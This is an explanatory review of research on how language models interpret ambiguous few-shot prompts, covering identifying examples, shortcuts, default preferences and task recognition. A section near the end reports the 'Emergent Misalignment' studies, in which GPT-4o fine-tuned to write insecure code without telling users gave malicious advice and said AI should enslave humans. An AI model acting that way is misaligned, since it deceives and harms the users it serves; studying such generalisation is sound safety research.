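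### Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts

The large benefit from human feedback was surprising because OpenAI had used it to make models follow instructions. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data included some ambiguous few-shot prompts. OpenAI had not released the data, so the researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning the original davinci model (continuing its training on a small set of new data).

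Each of three fine-tuning runs used 272 training prompts from four of the six tasks, with 4 to 20 examples per prompt, and held out a different pair of tasks for testing. In all three runs, the fine-tuned model closed the gap to text-davinci-002 on the held-out tasks. It appeared to do better than text-davinci-002 over the first eight examples, where the number of examples matters most.

A control model was trained on the same kinds of sentences, but with only one feature varying within each prompt. For instance, the subjects might include both humans and animals while every location was indoors. This model did not improve at all, so practice with the format and labels can't explain the gain. The gain seems to have come from practice at ruling out a rival feature, which the control prompts did not have. The held-out tasks used similar sentences and the same two labels, so the result does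 not show that this skill would carry over to, say, verb forms or translation.

### The same number of examples with different information

In AmbiBench, a longer prompt is more likely to contain an example that identifies the task, so the number of examples and the information in them increase together. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026) separates the two by keeping the format and number of examples the same and varying only whether the examples come from its ambiguous pool or its identifying pool.

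The experiment has two tasks. In Sports, the model must name the sport that the dataset assigns to a country. The identifying pairs use a distinctive national or traditional sport, while the ambiguous pairs use a sport whose link to the country could have several explanations. In People, the model must name a person associated with a company, such as its founder. The researchers tested two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, which have 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

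| Task | Model | Examples | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, identifying | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 30B | 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 5.4 |
| Sports | 30B | 4 | 15.1% | 41.0% | 25.9 |
| Sports | 30B | 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% | 39.5 |
| Sports | 235B | 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% | 15.6 |
| Sports | 235B | 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% | 27.5 |
| Sports | 235B | 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% | 40.0 |
| People | 30B | 2 | 73.5% | 90.8% | 17.3 |
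| People | 30B | 4 | 77.5% | 95.0% | 17.5 |
| People | 30B | 8 | 82.0% | 99.0% | 17.0 |
| People | 235B | 2 | 71.3% | 94.0% | 22.7 |
| People | 235B | 4 | 70.8% | 93.1% | 22.3 |
| People | 235B | 8 | 64.8% | 84.5% | 19.7 |

Identifying examples gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones in every row. On Sports, the gap grew to about 40 points for both models, because accuracy rose with more identifying examples and hardly changed with more ambiguous ones. On People, the gap stayed at about 17 points for the smaller model and shrank slightly for the larger one. The paper describes the gap as generally increasing with the number of examples, but this is true only of Sports.

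On People, the gap had less room to grow because accuracy was already above 90% with two identifying examples. Accuracy with ambiguous prompts was also fairly high, perhaps because the models' default reading often matched the intended one. The larger model got worse at People between four and eight examples. Even with identifying examples, its accuracy fell by almost nine points, which is more than the typical variation between repeated runs.

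Each pool held only ten pairs, so most 8-shot prompts from the same pool were nearly alike. The pairs in the two pools might also have differed in more than ambiguity. A pair with an unusual national sport, for example, also shows the model what kind of answer to give.

A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by using arithmetic. The task is to add, subtract or multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 17. The input (0, 0) is completely ambiguous because all three operations give 0, but 242 of the 289 possible inputs give three different answers. This let the researchers set the exact share of identifying examples. They also made 5% of the outputs wrong so that no single example was conclusive.

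When a quarter of the examples were identifying, an ideal Bayesian predictor's average error in inferring the task fell from 37% after two examples to 7.5% after eight. Most of the remaining error comes from the 10% or so of 8-shot prompts that by chance contain no identifying example (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10), where the predictor can only guess among three operations.

Small transformers trained on the task improved much more slowly as examples were added. When a quarter of the examples were identifying, their error was still 45% after eight examples and 13% after 32. When all of the examples were identifying, their error was 6% after eight. As in AmbiBench, the models used identifying examples but needed far more of them than an ideal learner would.

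### Choosing examples that remove ambiguity

A prompt writer can use the same principle by choosing inputs that have different answers under the likely readings. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* gives the pairs "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris", which fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". These tasks have different answers for the United States, Washington and New York. Adding "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" rules out "name the capital", while "Australia: Canberra" would rule out "name the largest city".

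An earlier method, from *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), does something similar when the label of a particular test input is ambiguous. The paper studies classification tasks with closely related labels, such as "love" and "joy" for online comments. A definition in the prompt made the task clear, but the model might still be uncertain between two labels for a comment like "I like making friends".

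The method first finds the two labels that the model, given no examples, rates as most likely for the test input. It then searches for labelled texts similar to the input and keeps those whose correct label is one of the two. The strictest version keeps only the texts that the model misclassified without examples, and only if the wrong answer was also one of the two labels. These texts lie on the boundary between the two labels, which the model has difficulty telling apart.

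The team tested the method on three datasets with two sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM 2. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Keeping only examples with one of the two likely labels raised the average score by 1.5 points over choosing examples by similarity alone. The strictest version raised it by 2.6 points, with a gain of 3.9 for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one.

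Choosing better examples helped more than adding examples. When examples were selected by similarity alone, going from four to eight left the larger model's average score unchanged and lowered the smaller model's by 0.2 points. With the strictest selection, both models did slightly better with four examples than with eight.

Part of the gain may arise simply because models tend to repeat labels that appear in the prompt. The two most likely labels usually include the right one, so showing only those labels hints at the answer, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

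### When more examples lower accuracy

Extra examples can also make a model less accurate, for instance by strengthening a competing interpretation of the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave twelve open models prompts that mixed three tasks. A star before two words meant "replace each with its opposite", a hash sign after them meant "swap them", and both symbols together meant "do both". The right answer to "\* Rich Humble #" was "Proud Poor".

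Accuracy on the combined task rose with more examples of that task but usually fell with more examples of the two simple tasks. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. This may be because the more examples of one simple task a prompt contains, the more often the models do only that task, as happened in one of the combined tasks.

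This effect depended largely on the symbols. When Liu and colleagues marked the combined examples and the test input with different symbols, adding more simple examples made little difference. The models seem to have matched the test input to examples that looked similar, and larger groups of similar-looking examples had more influence.

Correct examples of the intended task can also lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, kept the number of examples at 32 and edited some of them to change their sentiment. For example, they changed "can" to "can't" in the positive review "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and relabeled it negative. Every label was still correct, and an instruction beside each example named the task as sentiment analysis.

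On unedited test reviews, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% with the original examples to 56.9% when all 32 were edited. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less, so the loss of useful examples does not fully explain the drop.

The models may have inferred a different rule from the edited examples. "I can't say this film is wonderful: negative" fits the intended task, but it also fits "give the opposite of the most emotional word". Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the models picked up the reversal as part of the rule and applied it to ordinary reviews. The largest models in two recent open families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, were almost unaffected, but their smaller versions lost some accuracy.

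Reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, can copy too much from an example. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models worked solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, one worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. In one case, the example and the new problem both involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused the example's shortcut, which did not apply to the new problem. The task was clear in these prompts, so the harm came from treating different problems as the same.

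Accuracy can also fall when prompts get long. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with up to 160 examples on sorting software requirements into those that describe what a program does and those that describe qualities such as speed or security. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral-7B kept improving. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), lengthening the prompt helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below what the model achieved with no examples.

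### How common the declines are

Several models also got worse as the number of examples grew within the range typical of few-shot prompts. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table gives each model's F1 score, averaged over the topics, for each number of examples.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
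| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

The small gains of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini were not statistically significant, but the losses of the Llama models are too large to be due to chance. The prompt design may have contributed to these losses. A prompt with fewer than four examples leaves out at least one of the four topics, which could push a model towards the topics it has seen. Dwivedi and Soni also listed the examples in order of topic, so the last ones in a prompt could all share a label.

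Llama 3.3 70B lost much less accuracy in another study. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested twelve open models on classifying Ukrainian news by topic and predicting the outcomes of court cases. Ten of the models gave usable answers. Examples raised accuracy on news by an average of 24 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model to get worse, falling from 58.3% to 55.9%. On court cases, the average gain was 3.4 points, and two models declined by a point or less. None of these declines was statistically significant.

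Ovcharov then blocked Llama 3.3 70B's final position from attending to the examples but left them in the prompt. Its accuracy on news rose to 59.3%, which suggests that the content of the examples, rather than the extra prompt length, had caused the loss. But the gain was only about seven articles out of 204, and Ovcharov used a compressed version of the model.

More examples clearly improve accuracy when each one adds evidence about a shared structure. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out the layout of a small network of points and predict which point lay two steps away. The examples used networks with the same layout but different names for the points, so the models could not succeed by copying an answer. Every model did better with examples than without, and the gains levelled off as the number of examples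 rose towards 32.

### Tests on current models

No one appears to have published a test like AmbiBench on the leading models of late 2026. Nguyen and colleagues tested how GPT-6 Sol weighs a stated prior against measurements, but the model did not have to choose between two tasks that fit the same examples. Qiu and colleagues' experiment on recent Gemma and Qwen models comes closer, though its prompts named the task.

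Other tests of strong models use ambiguous requests instead of ambiguous examples. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), models had to turn questions with several possible meanings into database queries. GPT-5.4 covered all the meanings in 16.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.5%. A four-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task did so in 74.1%.

*Ambig-DS* (2026) gives AI agents data-science projects with an important detail missing, such as which quantity to predict. In a project on bicycle rentals, the score fell from 0.937 with the full description to 0.692 with the ambiguous one, and returned to 0.937 when the agent could ask what the user wanted. A model that must answer a few-shot prompt immediately cannot ask, so its answer depends on which interpretation it already tends to choose.

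## Which reading wins when the examples do not decide

When a prompt is underspecified, a model's answers show which reading it prefers by default. Si and colleagues measured this preference with prompts such as one pairing positive film reviews (labelled 1) with negative restaurant reviews (labelled 0). They then tested the model on reviews for which sentiment and topic implied different labels.

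Let h₁(x) be the label of a text x if sentiment decides, and h₂(x) its label if topic decides. In the examples, y = h₁(x) = h₂(x), while in the test inputs h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). The model's accuracy on a feature h is then

h-accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

where N is the number of test inputs, f(x) is the model's answer, and 1[...] equals one if the answer matches the feature and zero if not. If a model labels 900 of 1,200 test reviews by sentiment, its h₁-accuracy is 75% and its h₂-accuracy is 25%.

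A value near 50% is hard to interpret. The test set is balanced, so a model that always answered 1 or simply guessed would score 50% on both features. Si and colleagues shuffled the examples and corrected for any overall bias towards one label, but a model that can't detect either feature still looks the same as one that detects both and has no preference.

### What GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues applied this test to four families of tasks: sentiment, toxic comments, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and yes/no questions about a passage. In each family they set the dataset's standard task against several rival features. The 16-shot prompts had no instruction and used only 0 and 1 as labels. Each result is an average over three sets of prompts, with 1,200 test inputs.

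The two models were the original davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the standard task rather than the rival feature.

| Standard task | Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5 | 97.8 |
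| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| Toxicity | Race mentioned | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment | Length | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| Entailment | Negation | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Yes/no answer | Word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Yes/no answer | Question word | 39.8 | 79.7 |

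Both models strongly favoured sentiment over punctuation, length and single words. On sentence pairs, the base model tended to follow the rival features, such as whether every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, while the tuned model tended to follow the meaning. When the examples fit both entailment and genre (government document or fiction), the base model followed genre 87.9% of the time and the tuned model 28.7%. Neither model had a clear overall preference on toxic comments.

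The base model therefore departed most from the standard task towards genre, which is as much about content as form. Of the true surface features in the entailment tests, it clearly leaned towards only word overlap. On the film and restaurant reviews, it split almost evenly between sentiment and topic, so "prefers meaning" is too coarse a description when both features concern meaning.

Ability may explain much of the difference between the models. Si and colleagues chose large models because smaller ones often did no better than chance on entailment. A model that can tell government prose from fiction but can't recognize entailment will follow genre, whatever its bias would otherwise be. Si and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, which would have made the standard reading more familiar.

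### Attempts to change the preference

Si and colleagues then tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen feature:

- label words that name the feature's values, such as "government" and "fiction" instead of 1 and 0
- an instruction that describes the feature
- a fixed explanation after each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark"
- identifying examples, which replaced half of the 16 ambiguous ones

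The table shows the average change in h-accuracy for the chosen feature, in percentage points. The averages for the standard task leave out sentiment, which the models already favoured.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, to standard task | text-davinci-002, to standard task | davinci, to rival | text-davinci-002, to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting level) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
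| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Identifying examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model but worked well on the tuned one. Disambiguating examples helped both models, but they were the weakest of the four methods for steering the tuned model towards a rival feature.

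These averages hide large differences between features. The next table shows how far each method moved text-davinci-002 away from entailment and towards a rival.

| Rival to entailment | Starting level | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Identifying examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or fiction | 28.7% | +66.8 | +42.0 | +47.7 | +37.3 |
| Length | 27.3% | −4.5 | +6.8 | +26.5 | +12.8 |
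| Negation | 34.7% | −0.9 | +28.7 | +9.1 | +0.7 |
| Word overlap | 39.2% | −3.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 | +12.7 |

Label words raised the use of genre by 66.8 percentage points, to over 95%, but slightly lowered the use of word overlap. The choice of words probably explains much of this difference. "Government" and "fiction" describe the texts, so a model could choose between them even without examples. For word overlap, the prompt included the question "Overlap?", but the labels were "yes" and "no", which would fit a question about entailment just as well.

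### Why eight identifying examples can achieve so little

Label words sometimes had a larger effect than eight identifying examples, even though eight should leave an ideal learner in little doubt about the task. Si and colleagues suggest that models work partly by recognising a task they already know rather than by learning the relation between inputs and labels. This would also fit experiments in which random labels did little harm to performance. Label words help with recognition because they come close to naming the task. An identifying example labelled 0 or 1 helps only if the model compares it with the others and detects which feature predicts the label.

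They also found that all the methods worked worst against a strong existing preference. In Bayesian terms, a low prior needs more evidence to overcome it. But the prior can't be the whole explanation, as the sentiment tests show. Text-davinci-002 started with almost the same low use of punctuation, length and capitals, and eight identifying examples had very different effects:

| Rival to sentiment | Before | After identifying examples | Odds multiplied by about |
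|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2 |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 22 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 48 |
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.3% | 1,700 |

The last column is only a rough guide because it treats the percentages as probabilities, when they are shares of answers across many inputs. Still, if only the prior mattered, the same number of identifying examples would multiply the odds by similar amounts. The examples seem to count as evidence only to the extent that the model detects the feature that distinguishes them. Si and colleagues offer a similar explanation for word overlap, which they suspect is hard for models to recognise.

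The base model's results on entailment support the same conclusion. Examples that favoured entailment over genre reduced the model's reliance on genre, but its accuracy on entailment rose only to 53.4%, barely above chance. When the rival feature was word overlap, accuracy rose to 54.9%. The model apparently relied less on the rival feature but still couldn't do the intended task.

### Shortcuts planted in the prompt

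A shortcut is a surface feature that happens to predict the label. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts with four examples. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one label. The model could then get the label from either the example's meaning or the trigger. For the test, they added the same trigger to inputs whose correct label was the other one.

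This prompt is also underspecified. There are only two labels, so accuracy on the altered inputs is the share of answers that follow the meaning. The averages below cover four datasets of reviews and offensive posts, and four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Drop with trigger word | Drop with trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
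| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues checked that the triggers had not simply confused the models. Adding the triggers to the examples but not to the test inputs usually changed accuracy by only a few points. They concluded that language models are "lazy learners" and that larger models rely more on shortcuts.

The evidence for an effect of model size is mixed. The drop in accuracy caused by the trigger word roughly doubled between the smallest and largest OPT models, but the drop caused by the sentence hardly changed. On product reviews, the sentence harmed the largest model least. The effect of size was more striking in the older GPT-2 family, where the trigger word cut the large version's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 63% to 22%. The small version lost less than one percentage point, but its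 accuracy was already near chance.

OPT-13B still followed a review's sentiment about 57% of the time when the trigger sentence indicated the opposite label. Even in a test designed to draw the model away from sentiment, it remained the more common reading, though by a far smaller margin than in the tests with GPT-3. The trigger, an identical sentence at the end of several reviews, is also much more conspicuous than an exclamation mark. Models also used Shakespearean or biblical style, a less artificial cue, as a shortcut to some extent.

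With eight examples, putting a trigger in one did more damage than putting it in four. This would be odd if the model were choosing between two rules, because a rule based on the trigger would explain only one example. The model may instead have matched the test input to the one example that resembled it, much as the models tested by Liu and colleagues followed examples marked with the same symbols as the test input.

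Models can use text length as a shortcut for predicting the label, even when nothing has been inserted into the examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, chose the shortest available texts as examples of one label and the longest as examples of the other. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets and sorted the test inputs by length. On two datasets of difficult sentence pairs, the models did worse on inputs whose length did not match that of the examples with the correct label.

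The models showed little length bias with two or four examples. The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and usually grew stronger up to 32. Going from 5 to 10 examples can therefore remove a surface reading, but it can also introduce one if the examples happen to share an irrelevant pattern. On one dataset, a difference of about three tokens in average length was enough to produce the bias. Schoch and Ji found no consistent relation between model size and length bias in OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, which is further reason to doubt that larger models always rely more on shortcuts.

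GPT-3 almost ignored length when the standard task was sentiment. Schoch and Ji report their main results on entailment and paraphrase, where the correct answer is harder to find. Together, the studies suggest that models usually follow meaning when the meaningful task is familiar and easy, and rely more on surface features when the task is difficult or the feature is conspicuous. Copying, the usual mistake in Bakalova and colleagues' verb prompts, is both conspicuous and easy.

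### Preferences in newer models

Newer models also have default preferences, and the wording of the examples can change them. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. In one task, the examples labelled a green cube a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model then had to name a yellow cube. Answering "dax" means generalising by shape, and "fep" by colour.

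The models preferred shape overall, as people do. In this task, the preference was stronger when the objects appeared in photographs than when the prompt described them in words. With descriptions, the models relied more on shape when it came first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when colour did.

Word order is a surface feature, but it may be sensible for a model to use it. Allen and colleagues point out that people tend to mention relevant information first, so order could be a clue to what the writer considers important. These effects varied in size, and sometimes in direction, between models and tasks.

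*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) shows that examples identifying the task can have little effect even when a model interprets them correctly. The researchers made images in which different parts or properties suggested different objects. In one type, an object had another object's name written across it, and the model had to choose from 16 names. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the written word, out of those that followed either the word or the pictured object.

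| Model | Neutral question | Instruction to use the text | Five examples that follow the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.8 | 99.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.6 | 98.7 | 39.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 43.3 | 98.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.0 | 98.5 | 2.5 |

Instructions switched all four models almost completely, but examples made three of them less likely to use the text. The examples sometimes had a strong effect unrelated to their content. When two objects appeared one above the other, Gemma 4 E4B chose the lower one about 95% of the time after five examples, whether the answer in those examples was the upper or the lower object.

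Gavrikov and colleagues then asked the models to explain the pattern in the examples. Between 74 and 100% of each model's explanations correctly identified the rule about written text, although the models rarely applied it. In AmbiBench, by contrast, some models could do a task without being able to name it. The models in Gavrikov and colleagues' study almost never identified rules about other features, such as the image's colour channels.

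The comparison somewhat favours instructions, because the researchers used another model to search for effective wording but picked the examples at random. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Even so, the choice of examples does not easily explain why a model fails to apply a rule it can state.

Models also tend to follow explicit rules over examples in text-only tests. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) describes 550 mathematical problems in which two specifications of a function disagree. Models consistently followed a formal definition, or one put into words, over input-output examples. They also followed these definitions over ordinary descriptions, so the precision of a formal statement may matter as much as the fact that it is a rule.

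### A preference for simple rules

Some pairs of readings differ in complexity rather than meaning. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from two kinds of random process. In the simple kind, each symbol depends only on the one before it, and in the complex kind it depends on the previous three. A simple process is a special case of the complex kind in which the two older symbols have no effect, so any sequence from a simple process fits both. The trained models still predicted such sequences using only the latest symbol.

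Bayes' rule can produce this preference without any built-in liking for simplicity. A flexible family of processes has to spread its probability over many more possible sequences, so it gives less to each one. For a sequence of T symbols drawn from an alphabet of V symbols, the probability under a process that looks back s steps is approximately

log P(sequence | s) ≈ fit − [Vˢ(V − 1) / 2] · log T

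The fit term measures how well the best process of that kind predicts the sequence. With three symbols, the factor in brackets is 3 for the simple kind and 27 for the complex kind. If both fit a sequence of 300 symbols equally well, the simple kind wins by 24 × log 300, or about 137 in log probability. If each symbol actually depends on the three before it, the complex kind wins once the sequence is long enough, because its advantage in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with log T.

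Deora and colleagues found the same preference with numerical examples. The output depended either on all d input numbers or only on the first half. When a prompt contained at least d/2 examples but fewer than d, both kinds of rule could fit the examples perfectly, and the model's predictions were much closer to those of the simpler kind.

Transformers trained only on the complex kind of process showed no preference for simplicity. They used three earlier symbols even when one was enough. The preference therefore depends on the training data and doesn't come from the transformer architecture alone.

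To see whether the result extends to a large language model, Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 labeled strings of five to seven bits. Every label matched both the first bit and the majority of three chosen bits. On test strings where the two disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fit the majority rule but not the first-bit rule, its answers agreed more with the majority.

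This second result is weaker evidence than it appears. If the label always differs from the first bit, "give the opposite of the first bit" also fits every example and gives the same answers as the majority rule on all the test strings. GPT-4 might therefore have produced its answers without using a majority rule. Familiarity, as well as simplicity, might explain the first result, because using the first bit is a form of copying.

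The argument from flexibility doesn't directly apply to the verb prompts either. Copying and forming the past tense are each a single task, not families of tasks with different numbers of adjustable values. Any advantage copying has there must come from its prior or from the choice of verbs.

Models find simple explanations less reliably when they have to construct them. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models descriptions of invented worlds with some facts missing and asked for hypotheses that explain a set of observations. For instance, if the observations are that several rats and squirrels are mammals, "all rodents are mammals" explains them all. A model might instead propose one hypothesis for rats and another for squirrels, which is valid but needlessly complicated.

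The models found the simplest hypothesis more than 80% of the time when only one fact was missing from a world with a shallow hierarchy of categories. Accuracy fell sharply when several facts were missing and the hierarchy was deeper. GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models, did better than Llama 3 70B, but they too gave a valid hypothesis more often than they gave the simplest one. Eight worked examples of similar difficulty helped with the deeper hierarchies.

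These results are consistent with the experiments on small transformers. Those networks had been trained on two kinds of process and only had to choose between them, whereas Sun and Saparov's models had to search a large space of possible explanations. A few-shot prompt can resemble either case, depending on whether the model has already learned the intended task.

### Narrow and broad readings of harmful examples

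Examples can also leave unclear how widely a pattern applies. Suppose every example shows an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The examples fit a narrow reading, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests". Both readings predict more insecure code, but only the broad one predicts harmful advice about medicine or ethics.

The best-known evidence that models can adopt the broad reading comes from fine-tuning rather than from prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. A well-meaning assistant could have written the code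 for that reason, so the examples no longer pointed to a malicious one.

Soligo and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, looked for an explanation inside fine-tuned models and found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour, but only with an extra training penalty. The general behaviour fitted the training data better and held up better when the model was perturbed. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text. The broad reading may win partly because it is simpler, while the narrow one needs an added condition ("harmful, but only in code").

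Models fine-tuned on harmless facts about a historical figure, which identified the person only in combination, have taken on that person's views in unrelated conversations. A LessWrong post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, reports that examples in a prompt can produce this kind of generalisation without any change to the weights. It also reports that prompting failed to do so with three datasets from the original experiments, which were about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Fine-tuning results are therefore an unreliable guide to how broadly a model will generalise from the same examples in a prompt.

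## Recognising a familiar task versus learning the mapping

A model may do well on a few-shot prompt because it recognises a task it already knows. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" suggest sentiment analysis, even to a model that ignores which label goes with which review. Alternatively, the model may learn from the pairs which inputs go with which outputs. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these abilities task recognition and task learning. In their definition, a model that only recognises the task makes the same prediction however the prompt pairs the inputs and outputs:

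P(answer | test input, pairs) = P(answer | test input, inputs, outputs)

Both abilities lead to the same answer when the labels are correct, so researchers change the labels to tell them apart. An example of a prompt with correct labels is "A joy from start to finish: positive; Dull and far too long: negative", followed by the test input "I laughed the whole way through".

| Labels | "A joy..." | "Dull..." | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from the pairs |
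|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random (one possible draw) | negative | negative | positive | no reliable rule |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Symbols | foo | bar | a guess | foo |

### Random labels

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models with two methods each, giving 12 combinations. In the direct method, the model predicts the label from the text. In the channel method, it estimates how likely the text would be after each label and chooses the label that makes the text most likely. The models had between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, and the prompts contained 16 examples. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, but tested the two largest models on only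 six of them.

Replacing the correct labels in the few-shot examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In three of four further tests, examples with only wrong labels kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct ones. The exception was GPT-J on classification, where performance fell by nearly 10%.

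Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points but made little difference to the channel models. Taking the input texts from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Examples that listed only the inputs or only the labels were about as useful as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly used a mapping they had already learned in training.

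A similar result holds for models that process sound. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), shuffling the labels among audio clips did not change how often two models answered in the right format.

### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages hid large differences between tasks. They varied the percentage of correct labels, s, on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line:

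accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ measures sensitivity to correct labels. In their own set-up it was as high as 0.309 on average, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. With two possible labels, random labels are wrong about half the time, so accuracy would fall by about 15 points. Min and colleagues found an average drop of only 2.6 points, partly because the channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct one.

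Sensitivity varied across datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. That dataset has far more examples of one label than the other, so making labels wrong also changes which label is most common in the prompt. When the researchers balanced the labels in several such datasets, average sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, so imbalance can't explain the whole effect.

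The models barely beat guessing on most of the datasets with the lowest sensitivity. Wrong labels can do little harm when a model can't do the task with correct ones, so a small drop in performance doesn't always mean the model recognised the task. Sensitivity also rose as the prompt went from 1 to 16 examples, and fell when the prompt described the task in more detail. A description makes the task easier to recognise, so the example pairs contribute less.

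### Symbols and larger models

Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and symbols on 16 datasets. Their models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. For the symbol test, they removed any description of the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or signs such as "@". They reassigned the symbols for each prompt because even "0" has a negative association.

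When the labels were random, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. When symbols replaced the labels, small models did about equally badly however many examples they had, while large ones kept improving. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels. Accuracy from recognising a familiar task therefore seems to level off after a few examples, so a large model's later gains are more likely to come from learning the mapping from the input-label pairs.

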